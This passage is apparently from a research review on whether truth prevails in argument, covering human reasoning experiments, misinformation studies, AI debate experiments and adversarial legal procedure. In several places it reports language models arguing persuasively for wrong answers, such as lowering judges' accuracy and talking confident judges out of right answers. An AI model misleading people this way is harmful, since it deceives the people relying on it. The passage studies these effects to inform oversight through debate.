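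The next experiment used a logic puzzle. Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people say that nobody can tell without knowing whether Linda is married. After reading an argument for the right answer, 65 of the 166 people who had given this wrong answer switched. None of the 19 who had understood the puzzle switched after reading an argument for the wrong answer. People who were more confident in their wrong answers were just as likely to change them.

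Trouche and colleagues then altered the question so that the same argument was no longer valid. It persuaded only one of 26 people, so they were responding to the logic and not just the wording.

In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017) tested whether right answers to puzzles would spread among 226 students, divided into 12 groups of 11 to 25. In half the groups, students discussed the puzzles with their neighbours. In the other half, they could only show each other their answers. Discussion spread the right answer through whole groups, in one case starting from two of 14 students. Only seeing other people's answers didn't speed up improvement. In one discussion group, nobody started with the right answer, and the group never found it.

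The researchers also passed arguments about Paul and Linda down a chain of people online. Each person read an argument written by someone the previous argument had converted. After eight generations, the arguments were still as convincing as at the start. People seem to have rebuilt the argument instead of memorising it, since 18 of the 26 people converted by an incomplete version then wrote a complete one.

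Further experiments with the same puzzle compared arguments with other reasons to change one's mind:

| What people with the usual wrong answer learned | Switched to the right answer |
|---|---|
| 45 of 50 earlier participants chose the right answer | 0% |
| The same, plus an argument for each answer | 62% |
| 45 of 50 chose the wrong answer, plus an argument for each answer | 47% |
| The experimenters stated the right answer | 39% |
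| The same, plus an argument for it | 78% |

Nobody changed their answer after hearing only what the majority thought. Some people switched when the experimenters told them the right answer, but the researchers didn't test whether as many might have switched to a wrong one. Of those who switched on authority alone, 32% could explain the answer afterwards, compared with 63% of those who were also given the argument.

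Claidière and colleagues used a simple model to estimate how far a correct argument would spread. In each generation, 10% of people solve the puzzle alone, and the rest hear *n* arguments from the previous generation. If at least one of these is correct, it converts them with probability *e*. The share *p* who have the correct argument settles where

*p* = 0.1 + 0.9*e*[1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*]

If *e* is 50% and people hear one argument each, only 18% end up with the correct argument, compared with 49% if they hear three. However, the model assumes that nobody with the right answer is ever talked out of it.

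### When the right answer is hard to demonstrate

In these puzzles, the person who is right persuades the others by demonstrating the answer. That person needs the ability, motivation and time to do so, and the others must know enough to recognise a correct solution.

Even in simple arithmetic, a correct answer can fail to persuade. Trouche and colleagues gave ten-year-olds a problem about a collector who buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it again for €90. The profit is €20, but many children say €10 because they count buying the stamp back as a €10 loss. Of the 13 groups with at least one member who had solved the problem, only eight adopted the right answer, compared with 14 of 15 on two other puzzles. The researchers suggest that the children could show why €20 was right but not why €10 was wrong.

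Correct answers also prevailed less often when students in Argentina judged whether conclusions followed from their premises. In *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types*, Massolo and Traversi found that 115 students were right 71% of the time alone and 78% in groups. They conclude that "truth wins", the rule that one correct member is enough, best describes how the groups decided. But it fitted 78.6% of the groups' answers, barely more than the 77.1% fitted by a rule requiring two correct members. When only one member had been right, the group ended up right just 27% of the time. Each question had only two possible answers, so some of these lone members had probably guessed and couldn't explain their choice. In a second study, where the arguments were about abortion, the majority's opinion predicted the groups' answers better than "truth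 wins" did.

The perfect record of people who began with the right answer may also overstate how well people resist false arguments. Somebody who has solved the bat-and-ball problem has probably already considered 10 cents and rejected it, so an argument for 10 cents offers nothing new. The people who wrote the false arguments also believed them and weren't trying to get around a reader's objections. The language model that Jones and colleagues tested did try to, and in first conversations it talked 57% of confident judges out of right answers to reasoning questions. Those judges may have understood their answers less well than the puzzle solvers did. Still, the comparison suggests that people resisted the false arguments in the puzzle experiments partly because those arguments were weak.

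### Trust, lies and repetition

Sperber and colleagues accept that people are bad at telling from someone's manner whether they are lying. Even trained people struggle, including when the liars are three years old. In *Accuracy of deception judgments*, judges believed truths 8 percentage points more often than lies, so judges who heard equal numbers of each would be right 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. This shows that manner is a poor guide, but it is weaker evidence about checks on content, because judges in such experiments often have no facts to compare the statements with.

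Timothy Levine, an American communication researcher, argues more broadly in his *truth-default theory* that people normally accept what they hear without considering that it might be false. They become suspicious only when something prompts them, such as an obvious motive to lie, a contradiction with known facts or a warning from somebody else. This default works well because most people are honest most of the time. A judge who accepted statements at the average rates in the lie-detection experiments would be right about 60% of the time if 90% of statements were true, but only 48% of the time if 10% were.

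Experiments by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues in the 1990s seemed to show that belief is automatic. People read statements such as "A Monishna is a star", which they thought were about words in the Hopi language, and then saw a signal telling them whether each was true. Those distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues object that nobody had any use for knowing that a Monishna isn't a star. When other researchers used statements that would matter if false, such as "Patrick is a good father", the effect disappeared. Sperber and colleagues also ask how people could notice a reason for suspicion unless they were already watching for one.

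Levine's prompts for suspicion are much like the checks that Sperber and colleagues describe. The researchers disagree mostly about how much people check when nothing seems wrong. On either view, a liar who has no obvious motive and contradicts nothing the listener knows will usually succeed.

Repetition is another problem for the idea that people are vigilant. In 1977, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino had students rate the truth of plausible statements on three occasions. Students came to believe the repeated statements more, whether or not they were true. Lisa Fazio and colleagues found in 2015 that this happens even with statements that contradict what people know. Repetition helps true and false claims alike, but arguers may repeat one kind more than the other. Suppose judges accept 60% of true claims and 50% of false ones, and that repetition adds 10 percentage points. True claims keep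 their 10-point advantage if arguers repeat both kinds, but lose it if arguers repeat only the false ones.

Sperber and colleagues write that people also treat a widely held opinion as if each person who holds it had reached it independently, even when everyone got it from the same source.

In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), Hugo Mercier responds to such evidence by arguing that people are more stubborn than gullible. He says that propaganda and advertising usually fail when they contradict what people already think, and that false beliefs seldom change how people act. For example, very few of the people who said they believed a Washington pizzeria was hiding a child-abuse ring did anything about it. Some evidence from AI persuasion supports his view. After a chatbot argued for a conspiracy theory, people's beliefs shifted more clearly than their willingness to post in support of the theory.

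But Liu, Salvi and colleagues paid quiz takers for right answers, and Claude still lowered their accuracy by 15 points when it argued for wrong ones. Mercier's examples are also mostly of messages to large audiences, such as advertisements, where the persuader can't answer a sceptic's objections as they could in conversation.

### Cues that a liar can supply

A skilled arguer can imitate some of the cues that people rely on more easily than others:

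| Cue | How easily an arguer can supply it for a false claim |
|---|---|
| A calm, confident manner | As easily as for a true claim |
| Familiarity | As easily, by repeating the claim |
| Expertise and goodwill | As easily, unless the judge can check credentials or past accuracy |
| Agreement from other people | As easily, if the judge can't check who agrees |
| Specific facts and figures | As easily, if the arguer can invent them and the judge can't look them up |
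| Agreement with what the judge knows | Less easily, if the judge is well informed |
| Reasoning that the judge can follow | Less easily, unless the argument is long enough to hide the flaw |

Stafford's *Language models are persuasive* describes a 2025 experiment in which language models tried to change British adults' political opinions. Models that emphasised facts and evidence were more persuasive than models that used psychological techniques, and conversations containing more information persuaded people more. Stafford considers this good news for human rationality. But the researchers found no correlation between how inaccurate the claims were and how well they persuaded, so people apparently responded to factual claims whether or not they were true.

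A record of past accuracy is harder to fake, because an arguer has to be right repeatedly to earn one. But it protects only judges who find out which answers were right, so it made almost no difference to the people in Jones and colleagues' study who got no feedback.

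## What the judge already believes

Checking a claim against her existing beliefs helps a judge only when those beliefs are right. When they are wrong, she can hear a good argument for a true claim, weigh it correctly and still reject it.

### How a prior can outweigh an argument

A judge's *prior* is the probability she gives a claim before she hears the argument. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, is simplest when written in odds:

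odds after = odds before × strength of the evidence

The strength is how many times likelier the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

Suppose a judge gives a true claim a 10% chance, which is odds of 1 to 9. She then hears evidence that is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds become 4 to 9, or about 31%. If she has to accept or reject the claim, she rejects it, although the evidence was good and she weighed it correctly. A judge who started at 50% would have ended at 80% after hearing the same evidence.

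A strong prior also protects a judge against a misleading argument for a false claim, so it makes arguments matter less in both directions. If 70% of judges start out 90% sure of the right answer and the other 30% start out 90% sure of the wrong one, no four-to-one argument will change any verdict. Judges will accept the true answer 70% of the time and the false one 30% of the time, which gives truth a 40-point advantage that comes entirely from the judges' priors. If the proportions were reversed, the advantage would be −40 points.

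More evidence can persuade a Bayesian judge. A second independent piece of the same strength takes the judge who began at 10% to odds of 16 to 9, or 64%. A judge who began at 1% needs four such pieces to pass 50%, and they take her to 72%. Repeating one argument shouldn't move her any further, because the pieces have to be independent, and a short debate may not have time for four independent arguments.

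The judge's trust in the arguer also affects how strong she finds the evidence. If she thinks he would make a statement whether or not it was true, his making it is no evidence that it is true. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) describes transcripts from an earlier experiment in which a chatbot tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. The people most invested in a theory tended to resist, and some dismissed the chatbot as naive, including one who said it believed anything in writing. Someone who thinks that official sources lie and that the chatbot repeats them has little reason to change their mind, given those beliefs.

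### When the weight depends on whom the evidence favors

In *motivated reasoning*, a person gives evidence more or less weight depending on whether she likes what it supports. Suppose the judge counts a four-to-one study as only two to one because it hurts her political party, though she would count it in full if it helped. Her belief in the claim rises from 10% to 18% instead of 31%. To an observer, this looks much like a strong prior against the claim, since she remains unconvinced either way. But if she gives unwelcome evidence no weight, no amount of it will change her mind.

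To tell the two apart, an experimenter needs a case where people's prior beliefs give them no reason to treat welcome and unwelcome messages differently. In *The Fake News Effect* (2020), people answered factual questions with a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then read a message saying the true answer was higher, or that it was lower, and guessed whether it came from a source that always told the truth or one that always lied. Since they considered both directions equally likely, neither message gave them a reason to trust its source more.

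In a replication, people nevertheless rated messages that favored their party about 9 percentage points more likely to be true. They also rated true messages about 6 points *less* likely to be true than false ones. Part of this gap probably arose because people's guesses already leaned towards their own party, so true messages correcting those guesses tended to favor the other side. After adjusting for which party a message favored, the gap was 3 points.

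### Skill with numbers and political identity

*Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017) argued that people who reason well should be more biased on politically divisive questions. One person's view of climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but someone who disagrees with friends and colleagues about it can lose their trust. People therefore have a reason to defend their group's position, and good reasoners should be better at it. If bias came from careless reasoning instead, good reasoners should be less biased.

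The researchers showed 1,111 American adults a table of invented results. In some versions, it compared cities that had banned concealed handguns with cities that hadn't. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* gives an example:

| | Crime rose | Crime fell |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 |

Kahan and colleagues showed some participants a table of crime in cities with and without a ban. Crime rose in 75% of the cities with a ban and 84% of those without one, so the data favor the ban, but someone who looks only at the largest number might conclude that bans increase crime. For other participants, the researchers swapped the column headings, so the same numbers supported the opposite conclusion. Another group saw the table presented as a test of a skin cream.

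People who scored higher on a test of numeracy were more likely to read the skin cream table correctly. With the gun table, numeracy helped mainly when the right answer suited a person's politics. Kahan and colleagues estimated that highly numerate partisans were 45 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the data favored their side than when it favored the other. The difference was 25 points for less numerate partisans. The researchers concluded that numerate people did the arithmetic only when they disliked the quick answer.

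This famous finding has not replicated well. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, list one successful independent replication (in Australia), six failures and three mixed results. One of the failures, *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, had 1,114 participants, and Democrats and Republicans read its tables about equally well. Stagnaro and colleagues then ran the experiment on 2,355 Americans, using the original numbers and five political topics. Numeracy helped people just as much when the right answer went against their politics. On gun control itself, the results leaned in the opposite direction from the original finding. Whether the right answer favored their side made a 19-point difference for the less numerate half of participants and a 2-point difference for the more numerate half.

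Participants were still 9.3 percentage points more likely to read a table correctly when the answer suited their politics, and 8.1 points more likely after the researchers controlled for their prior beliefs about the topic. Those beliefs made a separate difference of about 6 points. Both prior beliefs and attachment to one side seem to affect how people read evidence, but it's doubtful that being good at reasoning strengthens the effect of that attachment.

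### Telling true from false, and being willing to believe

A person who accepts a false headline that flatters her party may be unable to tell that it is false, or she may hold headlines she likes to a lower standard. Psychologists separate these two explanations with *signal detection theory*, which assumes that each headline gives a reader some impression of how true it is, and that she calls it true if the impression passes a threshold. Her *discrimination* is the distance between the average impressions that true and false headlines make on her. Her *response bias* is how high she sets the threshold.

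Suppose the averages are one standard deviation apart, the impressions follow a bell curve, and she lowers her threshold by half a standard deviation for congenial headlines and raises it by as much for uncongenial ones:

| Headlines | True ones accepted | False ones accepted | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 69% | 31% | 38 points |
| Congenial | 84% | 50% | 34 points |
| Uncongenial | 50% | 16% | 34 points |

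Among congenial headlines, and among uncongenial ones, true headlines keep most of their advantage over false ones. But when the false headline is congenial and the true one isn't, the judge accepts each half the time.

People do seem to behave roughly this way. *Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) combined 256,337 judgments of headlines from 31 American experiments. Participants called 68.5% of true headlines true and 32.8% of false ones, a truth advantage of about 36 points. They were clearly more willing to call a headline true when it suited their politics, but their ability to tell true from false did not clearly change. *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach* found that political agreement did help people tell politicians' true statements from false ones, but this effect was about an eighth as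 large as the effect on their willingness to believe.

The findings of Sultan and colleagues also partly support Kahan and colleagues. People who scored higher on a test of analytical thinking were much better at telling true headlines from false ones, but their willingness to believe a headline depended more on whether it suited their politics.

A reader may have a lower threshold for congenial news because she wants it to be true, or because it fits what she already believes about the politicians involved. Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, looked for the cause in people's personalities. If the bias protects self-image and group ties, it should be stronger in people with low self-esteem or a strong need to belong. If it comes from firm prior beliefs, it should be stronger in overconfident people and weaker in those who readily admit they could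 be wrong. None of these traits reliably predicted the bias across statements about politics and COVID-19 vaccines, so the results gave little support to either explanation.

### Debates about COVID-19

All of this concerns people reading evidence by themselves. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested whether debate helps judges who already hold strong beliefs. From 650 people who answered surveys about COVID-19, they chose 34 whose views matched the scientific consensus and 34 sceptics. The judges then assessed specific claims that experts had checked against journal articles. GPT-4o argued in both debates and consultancies, citing sources and answering the judge's questions over three rounds. The judges completed 448 debates and 448 consultancies, and gave an answer before and after each one.

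| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points for both mainstream and sceptical judges. The researchers' headline figure of 15.2 points is the gap between mainstream judges' final accuracy in debate and in consultancy, and about half of it exists because consultancy made those judges less accurate. The same gap for sceptics was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance.

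The sceptics began almost as accurate as the mainstream judges, and the claims themselves help explain why. One true claim was that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical masks do. Someone who trusts masks might reject it because it sounds like an attack on masks, and a sceptic might accept it for the same reason.

Consultancy made judges less accurate even though true claims were easier to argue. When the consultant disagreed with a judge's first answer, it persuaded 75% of those who had started wrong and 51% of those who had started right, a truth advantage of 24 points. But more than three-fifths of these judges had started right, so accuracy still fell from 62.8% to 58.7%. Mainstream judges gave up a right answer 61% of the time, and sceptics 39%. Perhaps the sceptics distrusted the consultant as well as the health authorities, and this protected them here.

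Debate helped mainly by keeping judges from abandoning right answers. Of the judges who began with a right answer and were at least 70% confident, 13% abandoned it after a debate and 27% after a consultancy. Of those who began with a right answer but were less than 40% confident, 12% abandoned it after a debate and 41% after a consultancy. Debate was not reliably better than consultancy at correcting wrong answers. Among the most confident judges, it corrected somewhat fewer (33% against 42%), though that difference could be due to chance.

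### Debates about unfamiliar science

Most people have heard a lot about COVID-19. Carro and colleagues chose ten topics that people know less about, such as nuclear fusion and exascale computing, so their judges probably had weaker priors. Across all conditions, 507 people each chose between two general statements, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has built a reliable one. They then chose between two specific statements, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it only funded research into them. The researchers wrote the false specific statements to fit the false general ones.

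Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated the specific statements for 92 of these people. Before the debates, 41.3% of the people's judgments were correct, 17 points fewer than were wrong. Afterward, 57.6% were correct. Among the 80 people in consultancy, accuracy barely changed, from 51.3% to 48.8%, but average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, a larger increase than in debate. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the debate judges happened to start 10 points lower, and with so few people the 9-point gap between the final scores could be chance.

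After debate, accuracy rose from 61.7% to 70.2% among judges with the right general belief, and from 20.0% to 44.4% among those with the wrong one. The percentages imply that debate corrected about a third of the wrong answers in each group, 6 of 18 in the first and 13 of 36 in the second. The misinformed judges gained more because more of them started out wrong, not because debate worked better on them, and most of them still ended up wrong.

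The highest human accuracy, 65.3%, came from *weighted voting*. After the experiments, the researchers sorted people who had read the same debate into groups of three and weighted each vote by the person's confidence. These groups would have scored 45.8% before the debates. A simple majority vote reached 62.5%. Much of the benefit over single judges comes from combining votes. If three people are each right 60% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 65% of the time. But combining votes lowers accuracy when people are usually wrong. If each is right 44% of the time, their majority is right 41% of the time. Groups in which most members held the false general belief scored 44.4% with weighted voting, compared with 86.1% for the rest.

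When people discussed a debate in a chat room, their accuracy didn't improve (from 63% to 62%), but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

### Panels of models that gave way to the wrong side

Carro and colleagues found a more worrying result with language models in place of people. They told some copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on a three-copy panel to start with the true general belief and others to start with the false one, then had the copies read a debate and discuss it. A copy that was right but outnumbered gave up its answer 25.8% of the time, while a copy that was wrong and outnumbered accepted the right answer 17.7% of the time. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%.

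If false claims are easier to refute than true ones, an outnumbered copy with the right answer should have been harder to persuade than one with a wrong answer. Copies of one model tend to follow the majority (in panels of three, outnumbered copies switched about three times as often as the others), but conformity alone would affect right and wrong minorities equally. The researchers suggest that wrong positions may have been more persuasive, or that the copies held more firmly to the false belief they were given.

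The evidence is thin. The difference was not statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran, and it reversed in panels that mixed models and gave them different personal backgrounds. In mixed panels of three, outnumbered judges gave way 18.7% of the time when they had the right answer and 25.8% of the time when they had the wrong one. Overall, people in the human groups switched to the right answer about as often as to the wrong one.

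### Model judges with and without a prior

Single model judges gave mixed results too. With no instructions about what to believe, their accuracy changed as follows:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72% | 48% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma are clearly larger than chance would explain. The larger models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so a debate could help them only a little. Gemma, a small open model, responded mostly to the order of the arguments. It was right 68% of the time when the true side came first and 27% when the true side came second.

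When Carro and colleagues instructed the judge models to start from a false general belief, debate corrected some models and entrenched the belief in others. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 4% to 20%, while GPT-5.2's fell from 17% to 6%. The instructions told the judge both to answer from its assigned perspective and to revise that perspective if given good enough reasons, so the results may vary partly because the models prioritized different instructions.

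Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of their human judges and asked it to imitate them. After debates, the imitation judges were right up to 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the human judges. But they gave the same verdict as the person they imitated in only 66% of debates, no more often than GPT-4o did without any personal details.

### When priors help truth and when they block it

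On most factual questions, the judge's prior beliefs probably make the true claim easier to argue. Kahan and colleagues point out that few facts become signs of group membership. Americans don't split along party lines over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections, and people who understand science better usually hold more accurate views on such questions. McPhetres, Bago and Pennycook found surprisingly little partisan disagreement even on a range of scientific issues that people consider contentious.

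Judges' prior beliefs keep them from accepting a true claim when the mistake is common, when the truth sounds implausible, or when accepting it would mean siding with a rival group. Debate can still correct some people in these conditions, as when it corrected a third of the wrong answers about unfamiliar science. But judges who distrust the arguers may give their evidence too little weight to be corrected by it.

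The protection a prior gives also depends on who picks the falsehood. Suppose a judge holds accurate beliefs on eight questions out of ten. A falsehood drawn at random contradicts something she knows 80% of the time. An arguer who knows her beliefs and can choose the question will pick one of the other two, where nothing she knows contradicts the falsehood. Experimenters nearly always choose the question themselves, so their results provide little evidence about this kind of arguer. Rahman and colleagues tested a milder form of the problem by telling both debaters what an imitation judge believed. Accuracy was 78.5%, compared with 77.3% when the debaters didn't know, so neither side gained much from the information when both had it.

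## Courts and experiments on adversarial procedure

Courts have decided between opposing sides for centuries. A trial resembles a debate experiment in that partisan advocates argue before a judge or jury who did not see the events. Rules of evidence limit what the advocates may present, witnesses who lie risk prosecution for perjury, and the burden of proof determines which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive.

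In *adversarial* procedure, each side's lawyers look for evidence, and a judge or jury decides between them. In *inquisitorial* procedure, which is common in continental Europe, the judge does much of the investigating. In *An Economic Approach to the Law of Evidence*, Posner (1999), then chief judge of a US appeals court, likens the American jury trial to a debate and the inquisitorial system to a police investigation. He deliberately exaggerates the contrast; European lawyers also help to develop evidence. Cavallini and Cirillo (2025) argue that the real differences are in what the parties do before trial, how each side obtains evidence, how involved the judge is and how lawyers or judges question witnesses.

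Cross-examination is the adversarial system's main check on false testimony. Posner argues that people underrate it because it works mostly as a deterrent. A lawyer who expects it to destroy a witness's credibility won't call that witness, or will have the witness admit the damaging facts first.

There is less evidence that adversarial procedure helps jurors judge the testimony they hear. Kovera writes in *Expert Evidence* that cross-examination does not seem to make jurors better at noticing flawed research methods, and that an opposing expert makes them more sceptical of expert evidence in general. That scepticism does not necessarily help them tell sound testimony from flawed testimony, because it can lower their acceptance of both equally.

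The burden of proof also affects both true and false claims. In one of Posner's examples, the odds that X shot Y are 1 to 2 until a bystander testifies to seeing it. The testimony is eight times as likely if X did it, so the odds rise to 4 to 1, or 80%. That is enough in a civil case, where the claim only has to be more likely than not, but not in a criminal case if proof beyond reasonable doubt means odds of 9 to 1. A heavy burden protects innocent people but leads courts to reject more true accusations.

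### Experiments on finding and presenting evidence

Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, had participants play lawyers and controlled what share of the facts favored each side. Adversarial lawyers who found that the early facts went against their client searched harder than the others. The judge therefore heard a more even case than the facts justified. This helps when the early facts are misleading, but otherwise it makes a weak case look stronger.

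The same researchers had found in 1972 that adversarial presentation can offset a judge's bias. They led some participants to expect a particular verdict. Either two opposed presenters or one neutral presenter then set out the facts. The expectation influenced verdicts less when the presenters were opposed.

Experience can also give a judge strong expectations about a case. Posner imagines a judge who has seen many similar cases and puts the odds of guilt at 100 to 1 before the trial starts. With a prior that strong, ordinary evidence of innocence can't change the verdict. Lawyers who expect this will stop producing evidence, and the judge's expectations will then become less accurate. Posner thinks jurors are less prone to such strong expectations because they are new to the work.

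*An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (Block, Parker and colleagues, 2000) studied disputes in which one party knew a damaging fact. Inquisitorial questioning revealed the fact more often when the other party had no clue to it, while adversarial questioning did better when the other party had some clue. An opponent seems most useful when they have some idea what to look for, much as critics in AI debates helped only when they knew something the judge didn't.

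Taking a side can also change what an advocate believes. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025) argues that an adversarial role skews people's interpretation of the evidence towards their own side. If so, someone with time to prepare a false case may come to believe it. Jones and colleagues found that amateur advisers were least persuasive when they defended false answers they had rejected. Professionals might have less of this handicap if preparing a case makes them more likely to believe it.

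These experiments offer limited evidence for comparing whole legal systems. Guerra, Massenot and colleagues (2022) knew of only four experimental studies that compared how well the two systems find facts.

### Why two advocates can outperform one investigator

*Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) shows that two opposing advocates who each hide unfavorable evidence can do better than a neutral investigator, even if the investigator is on average as well informed as they are. This is because an arbitrator can learn from an advocate's silence, provided the burden of proof falls on the right side.

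Suppose there is a 50% chance that a builder caused a leak. A neutral investigator finds conclusive evidence 60% of the time and guesses the other 40%. Half of those guesses are right, so the investigator is right 60 + 20 = 80% of the time.

Now suppose the builder and the homeowner investigate instead. The builder, who knows the pipes, finds conclusive evidence 80% of the time, and the homeowner finds it 40% of the time, so they also average 60%. Each shows the evidence only if it helps their own case. The arbitrator puts the burden of proof on the builder, who loses if neither side shows anything. If the builder is at fault, the arbitrator always gets the case right. If the builder is innocent, the arbitrator gets it right only when the builder has found the evidence, or 80% of the time. Overall accuracy is 90%.

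If the arbitrator mistakenly puts the burden on the homeowner, accuracy falls to 70%, below the investigator's 80%. If both sides find the evidence 60% of the time, accuracy in this simplified version is 80%, the same as the investigator's. The gain therefore depends on one side being better informed and the arbitrator knowing which. It also requires that nobody can forge evidence, as in the models where a buyer learns from a seller's silence.

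*Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1996), an earlier version, attributes the result to increasing returns from one party's information. In the example, making the builder better informed raises accuracy immediately, while making the homeowner slightly better informed changes nothing because the builder still carries the burden of proof.

Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, conclude more cautiously that neither system is always better. They assume that the parties know more than the investigator but show the court only their most favorable evidence, while the investigator averages a whole sample. For example, one unusually high or low appraisal of a damaged house can mislead a court that sees only the highest and lowest appraisals, but it matters less in an average of ten.

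### How a naive jury can reach the right answer

Shin's arbitrator reasons about what the parties are hiding, but the jury in Froeb and Kobayashi's *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian* (1996) does not. This jury starts out biased and treats the evidence as a random sample, although each side has presented only what helps its case. It still reaches the decision it would have made with full information, as long as both sides choose to produce evidence.

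This is because the side with the stronger case can find favorable evidence more cheaply. Suppose 60% of the potential witnesses to an accident support the plaintiff and the rest support the defendant, each interview costs $120, and the jury will divide $10,000 in proportion to the number of witnesses each side calls. On average, the plaintiff has to interview 1.67 people to find a supporter, which costs $200, while the defendant has to interview 2.5, which costs $300.

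Each side keeps looking until another witness would cost more than it gains. With *P* witnesses for the plaintiff and *D* for the defendant, the plaintiff stops when

10,000 × *D* / (*P* + *D*)² = 200

and the defendant stops when

10,000 × *P* / (*P* + *D*)² = 300

Dividing the second equation by the first gives *P*/*D* = 1.5, so the plaintiff calls 12 witnesses and the defendant calls 8. The jury counts them and concludes that 60% of the evidence favors the plaintiff, which is correct.

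The same process cancels a moderate bias. If the jurors begin as though they had already heard four witnesses for the defendant, the defendant calls only four more, and the jury still weighs 12 witnesses against 8. But if the bias is worth ten witnesses, the defendant calls none, the plaintiff stops at about 12, and the jury puts the plaintiff's share at only 55%.

Kovařík and Carey's debate judge made the same mistake of treating selected facts as a random sample, and the true answer could lose badly. Each debater could reveal only a fixed number of facts. If the court in the accident case allowed five witnesses a side, the jury would hear five from each and learn nothing from the count. Word limits in AI debates may cause a similar problem.

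### When one side can spend more

In the accident example, both sides pay the same price per interview and have the same $10,000 at stake. Suppose the defendant is an insurer with its own investigators and pays $60 per interview instead of $120. A supporting witness now costs the defendant $150, less than the plaintiff's $200, even though fewer witnesses support the defence. The defendant calls about 16 witnesses and the plaintiff about 12. The jury puts the plaintiff's share at 43%, so the plaintiff appears to have the weaker case despite having 60% of the evidence.

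Unequal stakes have the same effect. An insurer that expects a hundred similar lawsuits may spend more on the first than that case alone is worth. If a plaintiff can't afford the interviews at all, the condition that both sides produce evidence isn't met. Milgrom and Roberts's result about competing sources also fails if the party who wants the truth known can't afford to reveal it.

Demougin and Deffains (2008), in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, find that adversarial procedure achieves any given level of justice at a lower social cost. However, personal wealth limits what each side can investigate. Inquisitorial procedure may therefore be better overall, because the state controls all spending on investigation.

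Differences in lawyers' ability also matter. Posner argues that juries magnify them, because a judge sitting alone can make up for a weak lawyer by questioning witnesses or suggesting arguments, while a judge in a jury trial hesitates to do so in front of the jury.

### Penalties, checks and reasons

*Nothing But the Truth* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2008) tested some courtroom safeguards on 324 people answering two-choice maths problems. For each problem, the researchers showed the correct answer to two participants, the "experts". One expert earned 50 cents for every listener who answered correctly, and the other earned the same for every listener who answered wrongly. Listeners knew the experts had opposite interests, but not which expert gained from correct answers. Listeners had 60 seconds to answer.

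| What the experts could do or faced | Increase in listeners' chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|
| Name an answer, with no penalty or check | 14 points, possibly due to chance |
| Exchange reasons | 43 to 44 points |
| Name an answer, with a $1 penalty for lying | 51 points |
| Name an answer, with a $15 penalty for lying | 56 points |
| Name an answer, with a 50% chance that the experimenter corrected any lie | 23 points |
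| Name an answer, with certain correction of any lie | 54 points |

The increases are relative to people who worked alone. Some of the increase may come from listeners attempting problems they would otherwise have skipped, since the researchers counted blank answers as not correct.

Penalties helped mostly by making the experts lie less often, which left listeners with fewer false claims to reject. A $1 penalty was small compared with the $5.50 that a successful liar could typically earn, but it made experts 41 percentage points more likely to tell the truth. The $15 penalty had only a slightly larger effect.

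The exchange of reasons is a better test of whether true claims are easier to argue persuasively. The expert who gained from correct answers always told the truth and the other always lied, so exchanging reasons didn't make them more honest. Listeners had to choose between a case for the right answer and one for the wrong answer, and they did much better than people working alone, though they could check some of the reasons by doing the maths.

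In a second analysis in *Competition in the Courtroom*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2009) divided listeners by their scores on a standard maths test. When speakers gave reasons or faced penalties or checks, low scorers did about as well as high scorers. But even when speakers gave reasons, listeners were less accurate on hard problems than on easy ones. The honest side's advantage still depended on whether the listener could follow the demonstration.

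### How often verdicts are right

Real trials rarely reveal who was right, so researchers can't simply score verdicts for accuracy. They can instead compare a jury's verdict with the one the judge says he or she would have given. In *The American Jury* (1966), Kalven and Zeisel found that judges and juries agreed in about 78% of criminal trials. In most of the disagreements, the jury acquitted someone the judge would have convicted.

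If judge and jury are equally accurate and make mistakes independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong. With *p* as their accuracy,

agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

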